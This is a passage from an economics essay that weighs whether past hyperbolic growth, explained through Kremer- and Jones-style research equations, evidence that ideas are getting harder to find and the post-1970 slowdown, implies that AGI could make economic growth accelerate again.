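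Roodman also objected that Garfinkel had not checked the errors in his invented example of a population that suddenly starts growing. A regression with the wrong shape usually leaves long runs of errors in the same direction, and Kremer had checked his regressions for such problems. The objection is fair, but Roodman's own curve fails a check of this kind. Roodman said he was open to the idea that growth accelerates in episodes, and he gave significant weight to the possibility that all the episodes are in the past.

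He was less satisfied with the theory behind the jumps. If output is a sum of exponentials, the seeds of every later revolution must have existed at the start, 2 million years ago in Hanson's version, and have grown unnoticed since. Garfinkel answered that economists have models in which growth shifts to a faster rate, for instance when industry overtakes farming. He also pointed to differences between countries that size cannot explain. China had roughly 30 times as many people as Britain, but the Industrial Revolution began in Britain. South Korea's economy may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's for much of its history.

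Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defended the single curve in the same discussion because he considered it simpler and thought that three exponentials fit the data after 1500 very badly. Garfinkel replied that a transition spread over several centuries and many countries need not look like a sum of exponentials. Maize and potatoes from the Americas also raised populations in Europe and Asia during those centuries, and their arrival was a one-off event. The data are best for the period after 1500, but either a single curve or a series of jumps can account for them.

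### Nielsen's case against an industrial take-off

Ron Nielsen's *Changing the Direction of the Economic and Demographic Research* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to Garfinkel's, arguing that the Industrial Revolution did not change how output grew. A take-off should make one divided by output bend downwards from his straight line. He finds no such bend in Maddison's data, either for the world or for Western Europe, where the revolution began. The only change he sees is the later shift to slower growth.

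Nielsen's line implies that the world's growth rate rose from about 0.2% a year in 1500 to 0.6% in 1820 and 1.3% in 1900. He claims that this acceleration was gradual and followed the same rule throughout, and that historians therefore don't need a separate cause to explain the take-off.

Nielsen's method is poor at detecting a take-off, however, because it plots one divided by output. On such a chart, the difference between $100 billion and $110 billion takes up more space than the difference between $1,000 billion and $2,000 billion, so large errors in the industrial era look tiny. Output grew faster between 1820 and 1913 than his line implies. The line gives average growth of a little over 0.9% a year, while Roodman's series, which also draws on Maddison, gives 1.4%. Over those 93 years, output grows about 2.4-fold on the line and about 3.6-fold in Roodman's series.

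The regional results don't fit together well either. The line for Western Europe reaches zero, which implies infinite output, around 1932, but the world line does so in 1979, and world output cannot be finite if Europe's is infinite. Nielsen also reports a large shift from a faster hyperbola to a slower one between 500 BCE and 500 CE, and he fits two separate hyperbolas to Africa's population, with a fourfold acceleration around 1870. Since he allows changes of this size, his results cannot rule out sudden changes in general.

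### Data that could separate the two

The accelerating curve and the series of jumps differ most clearly over the farming era. In Roodman's series, population grew about 34-fold between 5000 BCE and 1 CE. With his B of 0.56 for population, the growth rate should have risen about sevenfold over that time, whereas in a single farming mode it should not have risen. Even fairly rough data would show a difference this large, if the errors in the growth rates were smaller than about a factor of two.

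The present population figures are not good enough to show whether growth followed one accelerating curve or a series of jumps. Christiano showed how much the answer depends on the estimate for 1 CE. If population grew fivefold between then and 1700, the same steady rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it by 13,000, far more than anyone believes, so growth must have sped up. But if population only doubled between 1 CE and 1500, the same calculation gives about a 100-fold increase over those 10,000 years. The recorded increase from 10,000 BCE to 1 CE is 42-fold, and given the errors in the earliest figures, the difference is hardly evidence of acceleration.

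Further analysis of the standard series will not help much, because they share sources. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) notes that Maddison, like Kremer, drew heavily on McEvedy and Jones for early dates. New evidence would have to come from elsewhere, such as archaeological estimates for separate regions.

Regional data matter because jumps at different times in different places can add up to a smooth world total. In the discussion of Garfinkel's paper, the economic historian Anton Howes argued that each invention brings a limited gain that fades as its use spreads, and that what looks like one curve is many such gains in succession. A great improvement in manufacturing in 1300 would also have barely changed total output, because most of the economy was farming.

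To test this with regional data, researchers would need to date the start of intensive farming from tools or crop remains, without looking at population. Garfinkel was unsure whether existing studies do this or simply label whatever came before a rise in population as intensive farming. The jumps would be favoured if growth repeatedly jumped after the independently dated change and was flat before and after it, and the curve if growth rose gradually both before and after. Evidence about foragers would also help, since Christiano agreed that zero growth before farming would undermine continuous acceleration.

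Researchers should also fit both models to the same data, with the same allowance for random shocks and measurement errors. Christiano guessed that Roodman's model would beat separate exponentials on the Chinese population series, but neither side had run the comparison.

### What AGI would complete

If history followed one curve, "completes" has a fairly clear meaning. AGI would restore the feedback loop, and the old relationship between size and growth would resume where it stopped.

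If history was a series of jumps, there is no single growth trend for AGI to complete. Nobody could have predicted the industrial growth rate from the farming one. AGI might bring a third economic transition, but so might something else, or there might never be another. Growth after a third transition could also settle at a new steady rate, in which case output would not approach infinity at a fixed date.

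The contrast between one curve and a series of jumps is weaker if the jumps depend on the size of the economy. Hanson suggested that a new mode may be impossible until the economy reaches some minimum scale, or that a larger economy has more chances to discover one. Size would then affect when transitions come, but not growth between them. In the CES version, the growth rate rose about 250-fold after hunting had raised output about 480-fold, and about 140-fold after farming had raised it about 190-fold. Measured from one mode to the next, these steps correspond to a B of about 0.9.

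An endless series of such steps would also reach infinity in a finite time. Roodman noted that the growth mode after Hanson's next one could arrive within days and double the economy in seconds. With eight doublings per mode and a 150-fold speed-up each time, a mode in which the economy doubles every two weeks would last 16 weeks. The one after it would last about 18 hours, and all the rest together would take less than eight minutes. Hanson did not expect this, because growth would run into physical limits first.

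Karnofsky relies on this similarity in Cold Takes. If better data ruled out the single curve, he would replace Roodman's extrapolation with one like Hanson's, which also has a dramatic acceleration this century, though the limits might come somewhat later. He concedes that there is no strong reason for future modes to follow the pattern of past ones. His more modest argument is stronger. Growth has changed greatly before, so a forecast of another change should not require especially strong evidence. Davidson similarly argues that 120 years of steady growth are too few to rule out another increase in the growth rate.

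Garfinkel accepts part of this too. If growth has jumped twice, he thinks the chance of at least one more jump is above 50%, depending on one's starting assumptions. But that estimate covers a jump at any time and from any cause, so the case for AGI in particular has to come from how research and production work.

The past may also have combined both patterns. The economist Charles Jones built a model in which more people produce more ideas, those ideas allow further population growth, and institutions such as property rights improve. In his simulations, the most important single factor in the move to modern growth was an increase in the share of output that went to inventors. If he is right, the feedback from population to ideas contributed to the earlier acceleration but was not enough to cause it alone, so machine researchers would restore only part of what caused it.

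## How growing populations could speed up growth

If the size of the world economy affected its growth, either along a single curve or by triggering jumps, the most likely reason is that more people had more ideas. Economists model this with one equation for how people produce technology and another for how many people technology can support. Whether growth accelerates in these models depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how scarce land is.

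### The research equation

Trammell and Korinek describe research with a standard equation that Charles Jones developed in the 1990s:

g_A = c × A^(−β) × L^λ

Here A is the level of technology, meaning how much an economy can produce with given amounts of land, labour and machines. g_A is the growth rate of A, L is the number of researchers, and c is a constant.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much faster technology grows when more people do research at once. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make technology grow twice as fast. If λ is 0.75, they make it grow only 68% faster, because some researchers duplicate each other's work. λ could also be above 1 if researchers make each other more productive. The economist Simon Kuznets argued that people in cities innovate more because they can specialise and exchange ideas more easily.

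The exponent β (beta) describes how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, the same number of researchers produces the same percentage growth however advanced technology is. If β is 1, they add the same absolute amount each year, which is a shrinking percentage of a growing total. If β is between 0 and 1, earlier discoveries help researchers, but not enough to keep percentage growth steady. If β is above 1, each researcher adds less in absolute terms than before.

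Dividing λ by β gives the returns to research, r. In the long run, 1% more research input raises technology by about r percent.

### How technology limited population

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, combined an equation of this kind with a Malthusian economy. With a fixed amount of land, output in that economy is:

output = A × L^(1−θ)

L now stands for the whole population, because Kremer assumed that everyone has the same chance of inventing something, regardless of population size. The exponent θ (theta) is the share of output due to land. Dividing output by L gives income per person, A / L^θ.

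Suppose θ is 1/3 and the population grows eightfold without any change in technology. Eight times as many people on the same land produce only four times as much, so income per person halves. Technology would have to double to restore it. In a Malthusian economy, where income always returns to subsistence, each doubling of technology therefore supports eight times as many people. In general, population rises in proportion to A^(1/θ).

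Relatively small improvements in technology can therefore account for large changes in population. If θ is 1/3 and income is constant, the 42-fold rise in population between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE required technology to rise only about 3.5-fold.

Kremer called one third a generous estimate of θ. Landlords in sharecropping contracts usually took less than half the crop, and even very poor economies did work that needed little land, such as making clothes and processing food. He also considered a version with capital, in which the land share might be only 0.1.

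### The condition for acceleration

Combining the two equations takes two steps. Because population rises with A^(1/θ), its growth rate is 1/θ times the growth rate of technology. And because A rises with L^θ, the term A^(−β) in the research equation becomes L^(−θβ). The result is:

growth rate of population ∝ L^(λ − θβ)

The exponent λ − θβ is the growth exponent B. Growth is hyperbolic when B is above 0, which means λ > θβ. Dividing both sides by β gives r > θ. Income per person is constant, so total output follows the same rule as population.

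The table shows what happens each time technology doubles, if θ is 1/3 and λ is 1.

| β | r | Population multiplies by | Growth for a given population is divided by | Growth rate multiplies by | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 8 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 8 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 8 | 16 | 0.5 | −0.33 |

In Kremer's simplest version, β is 0, so ideas never get harder to find and the growth rate is proportional to population. He showed that the acceleration does not depend on this assumption. When β is 1, growth still accelerates, though more slowly.

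When r and θ are both 1/3, growth stays exponential, because each doubling of technology brings eight times as many potential inventors but also makes further progress eight times as hard. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate of about 1/3 for r in the modern economy. If r was also 1/3 in the past and land accounted for a third of output, population growth could not have produced the acceleration by itself. With a land share of 0.1, the same r gives a B of 0.7, so the feedback loop would have been stronger.

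### Two objections to Kremer's theory

China and India have had huge populations, but in recent centuries other countries produced much of the new technology. Part of Kremer's answer is that ideas cross borders. Belgium has far fewer people than Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, but Belgians use technologies that people all over the world invented. A country's own population is therefore a poor predictor of the technology available to it.

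Kremer also allowed for the possibility that poor people have less opportunity to invent. If a population grows because parents want more children, income per person falls, and the larger population might produce fewer ideas in total. With θ at 1/3, this happens only if each person's chance of inventing something rises faster than the cube of income. The effect matters little for the long-run theory, because when better technology makes the population grow, income per person and each person's chance of inventing something stay the same.

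The other objection is that technology might have accelerated regardless of population, because each invention made the next one easier. In the research equation, λ would be 0 and β would be negative. To make population growth proportional to population, β would have to be about −3, so each doubling of technology would make technology grow eight times as fast. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth rate did not rise eightfold. Kremer acknowledged that β could have been strongly negative until recently and then changed. He considered this less plausible than a theory in which research needs people, partly because modern science seems to build on earlier discoveries more systematically than tinkering did.

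### How the loop ended

Kremer's simplest version assumes that population adjusts immediately when technology improves, but real populations have a maximum growth rate. If θ is 1/3, population must grow three times as fast as technology to keep income at subsistence. Population growth of 0.3% a year is enough when technology improves by 0.1% a year, but if technology improved by 1% a year, population would have to grow by 3%, well above the world's peak rate of 2.1%.

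As technological progress accelerates, population eventually grows too slowly to keep up, and income per person rises. At first, higher income lets more children survive. As income rises further, families have fewer children, partly because higher wages mean parents give up more income to spend time raising them, and partly because parents spend more on each child's education. Population growth then slows, even though output is rising faster than ever. In Kremer's fuller model, accelerating growth therefore causes the demographic transition.

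The order of events fits history, but the timing is harder to reproduce. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999) simulated a similar economy from 25,000 BCE onwards. In the main simulation, population growth peaks around 2025, about six decades later than it actually did, and world population levels off at more than 25 billion. Jones warned readers not to take the model's predictions about the future seriously.

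### Steady growth from the same equation

Now suppose that higher output no longer leads to more people and that the number of researchers grows at some fixed rate, n. For technology to grow steadily, the extra researchers must exactly make up for the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. L^λ grows at λ × n and A^β grows at β × g_A. Setting these equal gives:

g_A = r × n

If r is 1/3 and the number of researchers grows by 3% a year, technology grows by 1% a year, and its growth tends to return to this rate. If technology grows faster than 1%, the number of researchers grows too slowly to offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, so growth slows. If technology grows more slowly, the new researchers more than make up for the added difficulty, and growth picks up.

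When population grows and land does not, each person has less land to work with. In Kremer's model, long-run income per person in a modern economy therefore grows at (r − θ) × n. If r is above θ, which is also the condition for a Malthusian economy to accelerate, research more than makes up for the shortage of land and people get steadily richer. If r is below θ, technology still improves, but population growth uses up all the gains.

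Steady growth at r × n also requires the number of researchers to keep rising. If it stops rising, technology keeps improving, but ever more slowly. With a β of 3, each doubling of technology then takes eight times as long as the one before. Growth may therefore not continue at today's pace once the world's population stops increasing, unless more people move into research or something else adds to research input.

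### Scale effects on growth and on income

The equation g_A = r × n was a response to a problem in earlier growth theory. In the economist Paul Romer's influential 1990 model, β is 0 and λ is 1, in the notation used here. With these values, a fixed number of researchers produces steady growth, and doubling their number permanently doubles the growth rate, which is called a scale effect on the growth rate.

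Twentieth-century data are hard to reconcile with Romer's equation. Jones (2002) reports that the share of American workers in research and development tripled between 1950 and 1993, to more than 0.75%. The workforce also grew, so the number of researchers more than tripled. If technology had been growing by 2% a year at the start, the equation would imply growth of more than 6% a year by the end, but no such increase occurred. *Growth Without Scale Effects* describes a similar pattern across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, where research effort increased after World War II but growth rates stagnated or fell.

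Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, concluded that such evidence contradicts the growth-rate effect. He changed Romer's model so that long-run growth depends on population growth instead of population size, which means β is above 0 in the research equation. Economists call such a model semi-endogenous because research drives growth inside the model, but the rate of population growth is set outside it.

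In this model, a larger population raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate. Suppose the number of researchers doubles once and then grows at its old rate. Technology grows faster for a while because the extra researchers make discoveries sooner, but its growth rate then returns to r × n. Technology ends up 2^r times as high as it would otherwise have been, or 26% higher if r is 1/3. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, found that models based on nonrival ideas generally have a scale effect on either the level of technology or its growth rate.

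Kremer was less sure that the postwar record settled the matter. He suggested that growth might have been stable for temporary reasons, or because something other than invention had started to limit it.

The past acceleration could have happened even if a larger population raised only the level of technology and not its long-run growth rate, as long as population could grow in response. Suppose r is 2/3 and θ is 1/3. Doubling the population eventually raises technology by 59%, which supports four times the original population. Those people raise technology further, and the cycle repeats. If r is only 1/3, doubling the population raises technology by 26%, which is just enough to support the doubled population. Evidence against Romer's equation is therefore not evidence against hyperbolic growth in the Malthusian past.

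### Whether the same numbers fit both eras

The model would be more convincing if one set of values for λ and β explained both the acceleration and the steady growth. To find such a set, Kremer assumed that technology in modern economies grows by 2% a year while population grows by 1%, which makes r equal to 2. He also assumed that B was 1 in the past and θ was 1/3. Together, these assumptions give a λ of 1.2 and a β of 0.6.

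An r of 2 is six times the later estimate that Trammell and Korinek cite. Much of the difference comes from what counts as research input. Kremer used the growth of the whole population, while later estimates use the growth of research effort, which has been much faster because a rising share of people work in research. Faster growth in input for the same progress implies a lower r.

Historical population figures don't settle which value is right, because B depends on λ, β and θ together. Roodman's estimate of B for population is 0.56, and quite different combinations produce it:

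| Land share θ | λ | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 1 | 1.3 | 0.76 |
| 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 1.3 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 4.4 | 0.23 |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 1.9 | 0.39 |

An r of about 1/3 is possible if land accounted for roughly 10 to 15% of output, but not if it accounted for a third. All of these combinations assume that population growth alone caused the acceleration. If people also became better at research, or spent more time on it, a lower r could also fit the historical data. So even with a perfect record of ancient populations, we couldn't tell how much progress additional machine researchers would bring.

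### What the model implies for AGI

The research equation stays the same after the demographic transition, but extra output no longer leads to more researchers. The model predicts steady growth whenever this feedback loop is broken, so the steady growth of the past century does not show that the loop cannot work. The earlier acceleration depended on the loop, so it gives no sign that growth is about to speed up again.

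The model supports the claim about AGI only if research input can accumulate again, with higher output paying for more machine researchers. Even then, r must exceed a threshold, which is different for machines than for farmers.

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) treat the model's record of explaining past growth as moderately strong evidence that AI able to replace human workers would cause explosive growth of 30% a year or more. They say the model explains why growth accelerated under Malthusian conditions and why the acceleration ended as population growth slowed. They also argue that it correctly limits long-run growth to about the fastest rate at which populations grow, around 3% a year.

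Economists already knew the first two of these facts well when they built the model, so explaining them is less impressive than predicting them would have been. The limit on long-run growth is a rough test, because it depends on r and on how fast the share of people in research rises. The model's main advantage over Roodman's fitted curve is that it can explain why growth stopped accelerating.

### Property rights and the share of effort spent on ideas

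Jones's 1999 model includes the same feedback from population to ideas, but Jones also varies the share of output that goes to inventors, which determines the share of people who work on new ideas. Patents, prizes and wealthy patrons can all raise inventors' share of output. So can secure property rights in general, since a patent is worth little if its owner can't safely sell anything.

In his simulation, people produced about 110,000 times as many new ideas per year in the twentieth century as they did between 25,000 and 10,000 BCE. Population growth accounts for a factor of 108, and help from earlier discoveries for a factor of 4. The remaining factor of 245 comes from inventors receiving a larger share of output. If that share had stayed at its nineteenth-century level, modern growth would still have arrived in the simulation, but more than 300 years later.

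The factor of 245 comes from fitting the model to population data, not from measuring property rights. Jones assumed that inventors received 5% of output in the twentieth century, then chose the share for each earlier period so that the simulated population matched the historical figures. The share therefore also reflects whatever the model leaves out, such as literacy, printing and scientific method. For the years between 500 BCE and 600 CE, the fitted share is zero, which would mean that nobody had a new idea in that period, even though Euclid wrote his geometry then. When Jones held the share constant, the simulation still produced thousands of years of slow growth followed by a sharp rise, although the simulated population was too large.

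The two influences also strengthen each other. Better rewards for inventors bring more ideas when there are more people to respond to them. This may be why earlier periods of rapid progress, such as those in ancient Rome and China, did not last. Jones suggests that institutions that encouraged invention came and went, and that when they disappeared, population growth used up the gains.

Jones does not discuss AGI, but in his model growth would accelerate again if output could buy researchers. He uses a λ of 0.75 and a β of 0.5, so r is 1.5, far above the land share of 1/3. Paying inventors a larger share of output could not have the same effect, because a 5% share can rise at most twentyfold, and each increase raises the level of technology without permanently raising its growth rate.

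### Education and smaller families

Oded Galor, at first with David Weil, developed unified growth theory, which uses one model for the Malthusian era, the industrial take-off and the modern economy. It also starts with larger populations producing more technology. Faster technological change then makes education more valuable, because educated people can adapt to new methods more easily. Parents respond by having fewer children and educating each one more. Better-educated people improve technology faster, which raises the value of education again.

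In this theory, the number of people matters most at the beginning and their education matters more later. That helps explain how income growth could take off just as birth rates fell, which is hard to explain by population size alone. Jones points out that in Galor and Weil's model, forces present from the start lead to something like an industrial revolution, without needing a lucky event or a change in laws.

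Unified growth theory makes no prediction about AGI, because the researchers in its models are people whose parents choose how many children to have. Extending it to machines would probably favour acceleration. Parents had to choose between more children and better-educated ones because every child needs a separate education. A company can copy a trained AI system without training each copy, so it can have more researchers without making each of them less skilled. But growth would still depend on whether ideas get harder to find faster than the copies multiply, and the history of schooling and family size gives little information about that.

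### Institutions

Other economists see institutions as the deeper cause of growth. Douglass North, and later Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson, argued that secure property rights, limits on rulers and open markets determine whether it is worthwhile for people to invest and invent. Institutions can explain differences in growth between countries that population cannot.

Kremer agreed that institutions matter greatly when comparing countries or short periods. He argued that over very long periods their effects would average out and leave the effect of population, provided good institutions were no more common when populations were large. But they may have been more common then. Larger and denser populations need courts, markets and written contracts more, and can more easily fund them. If institutions improved as populations grew, a regression of growth on population would attribute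 some of their effect to the number of inventors.

Under institutional theories, whether AGI makes growth accelerate depends on whether laws and markets let people build machine researchers, use their discoveries and profit from them. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that these theories should make people less confident that a larger workforce of machines would be enough for explosive growth. They still find the argument from increasing returns persuasive, even if it turns out to explain past growth poorly. Their view is reasonable as an account of production, since doubling every input and improving technology should more than double output if institutions allow it. It is unclear whether institutions would allow such rapid growth, because no past economy has had to adapt to growth of 30% a year.

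## The slowdown since about 1970 and its explanations

World growth since about 1970 has been broadly steady, as the research equation predicts for an economy with a broken feedback loop. But world growth combines several series that changed at different times, so an explanation that fits one may not fit the others.

### When each series changed

World population growth peaked first. It has fallen from 2.1% a year in 1968 to a little under 0.9% now, according to the United Nations.

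In Roodman's series, GWP grew fastest between 1950 and 1970. Subtracting population growth gives the approximate growth of output per person:

| Period | GWP | Population | GWP per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1970 | 4.9% | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| 1970–2000 | 3.3% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| 2000–2019 | 3.7% | 1.2% | 2.5% |

International Monetary Fund figures put GWP growth since the Covid-19 pandemic at a little over 3% a year.

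Growth in output per person slowed sharply after 1970 and then partly recovered after 2000, when China and India were growing quickly. Population growth slowed throughout. GWP growth was 1.2 percentage points lower in 2000–2019 than in 1950–1970, and slower population growth accounts for about 0.8 points of the difference.

The 1950s and 1960s are also an unusual starting point. Western Europe and Japan were rebuilding after the war and adopting technology that American firms already used. In Maddison's estimates, income per person in Western Europe grew by about 4% a year between 1950 and 1973 and by less than 2% a year over the next 25 years. In Japan, growth fell from about 8% to a little over 2%. Copying can sustain such fast growth only until a country has caught up, so some of the slowdown would have happened even if research had continued as before.

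Growth in the leading economies is better evidence of changes in research, because these economies have fewer foreign technologies left to copy. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for the past 150 years (Jones 2021, *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*). That is roughly a twentyfold increase, with no lasting acceleration.

Growth in output per hour of work has varied more. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, it was nearly 3% a year from 1947 to 1973, about 1.5% from then until 1990, about 2.5% from 1990 to 2007, and about 1.5% from 2007 to 2019. Since 2019 it has been about 2%. Growth in income per person slowed less after 1973, partly because many more women took paid jobs.

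Income per person in the United States, the leading economy, grew at a roughly constant 2% a year for a century before the world economy slowed. GWP rose about twelvefold between 1870 and 1970, which on Roodman's curve should have made growth about four times as fast. World growth did rise by nearly that much, from 1.4% a year in 1820–1913 to 4.9% in 1950–1970. Most of this acceleration must have come from faster population growth and from more countries taking up industrial technology, rather than from faster progress at the frontier.

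### What the demographic transition explains

Scott Alexander's essay *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* attributes the end of the acceleration to the demographic transition. He charts how long the world economy took to double at different times in history. The doubling times shorten along a nearly straight line that points to the early twenty-first century, but around 1960 they stop shortening.

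The break looks especially sharp because Alexander, like Roodman, measures time backwards on a logarithmic scale, in his case from 2020. If he had counted back from 2100, the most recent points would be closer together and the change of direction would be less obvious.

Fewer births directly explain slower population growth, and therefore much of the slower growth of GWP, but they poorly explain the productivity slowdown that began around 1973. Children born in 1970 could not have become researchers until the 1990s, so a fall in births after 1968 could not have reduced the number of inventors in the 1970s. The number of researchers also kept rising quickly, because a growing share of people went into research.

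The demographic transition does help explain why growth in the most advanced countries had stopped accelerating earlier. Alexander notes that most new technology comes from a few of these countries, where birth rates fell sooner than elsewhere. He dates the end of hyperbolic growth in Britain to the second half of the nineteenth century. On this account, the feedback loop ended in the most advanced countries several decades before it ended for the world.

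### Measuring whether ideas get harder to find

Technology has not improved faster despite the rapid growth of research, as it should have if more researchers produce more ideas. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) investigates why by measuring research productivity, defined as the growth rate of technology divided by the number of researchers. Research productivity should stay constant if β is 0, as in Romer's model.

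For the US economy as a whole, they measured technology by total factor productivity, which is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not account for. According to a 2017 draft of their paper, they measured research effort by taking national spending on research and development (R&D) and other intellectual property, such as software, books and films, and dividing it by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. This gives the number of highly educated workers that the money could have hired.

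Dividing research spending by wages matters because wages rise as technology improves. If a laboratory employs the same ten scientists for decades, it spends more on them each year, even after inflation. Measured by spending alone, research would then seem to become less productive even if the scientists achieved as much as ever. Dividing by wages also roughly adjusts for talent. If firms hire the most able researchers first, the less able people they hire later earn less and so add less to the total.

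By this measure, US research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the early 2000s, while research productivity fell by a factor of 41. Research productivity fell by more than effort rose because productivity growth also slowed, by a factor of just under 2. If research productivity keeps falling at this rate, the economy must double its research effort about every 13 years to keep growing at the same pace.

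Some economists had argued that national totals could be misleading. A larger economy makes more kinds of products, so its researchers may be spread across more of them. If the number of products grows as fast as the number of researchers, each product has as many researchers as before and could keep improving at the same rate. Bloom and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation for individual technologies and firms.

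### Chips, crops, medicine and firms

The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, a growth rate of 35% a year. Bloom and colleagues measured the research effort behind this by adding up the relevant R&D of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers. Effort rose 18-fold while the growth rate stayed the same, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18. Other ways of counting the industry's relevant R&D give falls of 8-fold to 26-fold. Counting only Intel's R&D gives a 347-fold fall, but Intel was a tiny part of the industry in 1971.

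For crops, the measure of technology was the yield of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat, and the measure of effort was spending on research to improve those yields, defined in two ways. Research productivity fell for corn, soybeans and wheat under both definitions. For cotton, it fell by 3.4% a year under one and rose by 1.3% a year under the other.

For medicine, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" compares the years of life saved by better survival from cancer and heart disease with the number of scientific publications or clinical trials. Each cancer-related clinical trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one in 2006. Research productivity for cancer had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s, however, so in some fields discoveries may become easier before they become harder. Publications and trials are also a cruder measure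 of research effort than spending, because a change in how often scientists publish would look like a change in effort.

The table gives results from the 2017 draft. Ranges show the results of different measures.

| Case | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn | 1969–2009 | −6.2% to −9.9% | 4.5 to 7.2 |
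| Soybeans | 1969–2009 | −4.4% to −7.3% | 3.8 to 6.3 |
| Wheat | 1969–2009 | −3.3% to −6.1% | 3.7 to 6.8 |
| Cotton | 1969–2009 | −3.4% to +1.3% | −0.9 to 2.5 |
| Cancer, all types | 1975–2006 | −0.6% to −5.1% | n/a |
| Breast cancer | 1975–2006 | −6.8% to −10.1% | n/a |
| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | −3.7% to −7.2% | n/a |
| Public companies | Three decades | −4.5% to −14.5% | 0.9 to 1.8 |

The broadest check on the case studies compares the R&D spending of US public companies with the growth of their sales, market value, employment and sales per worker. Research productivity fell in more than 85% of the companies. These measures can change for reasons unrelated to new ideas, such as a rival going out of business, so the company results are less precise than those for chips or crops.

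Research on chips has become harder almost as quickly as research on corn, but β is far lower for chips because it measures the increase in difficulty relative to the progress made. Between 1971 and 2014, chips improved about 3 million-fold, and achieving another doubling became 18 times as hard. A β of 0.2 fits these figures because 3 million to the power 0.2 is about 20. Corn yields rose much less over a similar period, so a similar increase in difficulty implies a much higher β.

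For the whole economy, Jones later put β at roughly 3 if λ is 1, which makes the returns to research, r, about 1/3. If researchers duplicate some of each other's work and λ is 0.75, β is about 2.25 but r is still 1/3, because long-run data on steady growth mainly measure how fast technology grows relative to research effort. *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (2014) gives a similar r of 0.38, based on estimates of 1.61% annual growth in ideas and 4.2% annual growth in research. Its method comes from Jones's earlier work, so the two results are not independent.

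### How far harder ideas explain the slowdown

The evidence against constant research productivity is strong. Even if US research effort rose only half as much as Bloom and colleagues estimated, it still rose more than tenfold, while productivity growth did not increase.

It is less clear that a shortage of good ideas is the cause. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, object to using total factor productivity as a measure of innovation because it can change for other reasons, such as workers moving from badly run firms to better ones. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge this problem and concede that a more accurate title for their paper would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Their results for chips and crops avoid the objection because they use physical measures of progress.

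The gradually increasing difficulty of finding new ideas also doesn't explain why productivity growth slowed around 1973 in particular. Research effort had been rising for decades before then, and growth had not fallen much. The economist Robert Gordon's explanation fits the timing better. He argues that recent information technology has not raised productivity as much as the major inventions of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries did. If those inventions had mostly spread through the economy by the 1970s, productivity growth would have slowed even if research continued to produce ideas at the same rate. He regards the faster growth between 1996 and 2004 as a temporary exception.

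### Growth from schooling and a rising research share

Steady growth of 2% a year suggests an economy that could continue in the same way indefinitely. Jones's accounting for the United States since 1950 suggests otherwise. He attributes only about 20% of the growth in income per person to population growth, the one source in his model that can sustain growth for ever. The remaining 80% or so came from three changes that cannot continue indefinitely:

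- **Schooling.** Workers spent more years in education, which accounts for about a quarter of US growth in recent decades.
- **Allocation.** People and capital moved to places where they were more productive, for example as barriers that had kept talented people out of some jobs weakened.
- **Research share.** A growing share of the world's workers went into research.

Years of schooling are limited by the length of a working life. Allocation can improve only until people and capital are put to their best use, and the share of people in research cannot exceed 100%. So none of these changes can raise the growth rate permanently. In Jones's figures, population growth contributes about 0.4 percentage points a year, a fifth of the actual growth rate.

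Frontier growth may therefore have stayed near 2% because temporary gains happened to offset the growing difficulty of research. Jones (2023), in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, repeats the warning that these gains are temporary. As they run out, growth should slow even if research productivity falls no further.

Jones's estimates of how much each input contributed to past growth assume that long-run growth comes from research and that research needs people. If ideas had other important sources, such as workers learning on the job, he could be overstating how much research contributed. His argument is also more relevant to future growth than to the 1970s. The share of people in research was still increasing then, so a falling share cannot explain why productivity slowed, though smaller gains from schooling could have contributed to slower growth later.

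### Research that replaces earlier research

The economist James Bessen and his colleagues argue that ideas have not become harder to find. In their view, research produces more than it used to, but a growing part of the gain is lost because new products make older ones worthless sooner.

Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) ask in *The Rising Returns to R&D* why companies have increased R&D spending considerably, even after inflation, if their research productivity is really falling by 8 to 10% a year. Managers should have noticed such a decline and cut their R&D budgets.

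One study used Census Bureau records of American manufacturers from 1976 to 2018, including many small firms, to estimate how much output rises when a firm has more R&D. It treated R&D as a stock of knowledge that grows with each year's spending and shrinks as knowledge becomes obsolete. It found that a 1% larger stock raised output by more in recent decades than in the 1970s. The return on an extra dollar of R&D also doubled, whether the study assumed that 10% or 30% of the stock became obsolete each year.

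They inferred faster obsolescence from this higher return. A firm should keep investing in research until the last dollar earns just enough to cover interest and the knowledge's loss of value. If the interest rate is 5% and 10% of knowledge becomes obsolete each year, the firm needs a return of about 15%. If the required return doubles to 30% while interest stays at 5%, obsolescence must have risen to 25%. In the data, interest rates and the after-tax cost of R&D both fell, so neither can explain the higher return.

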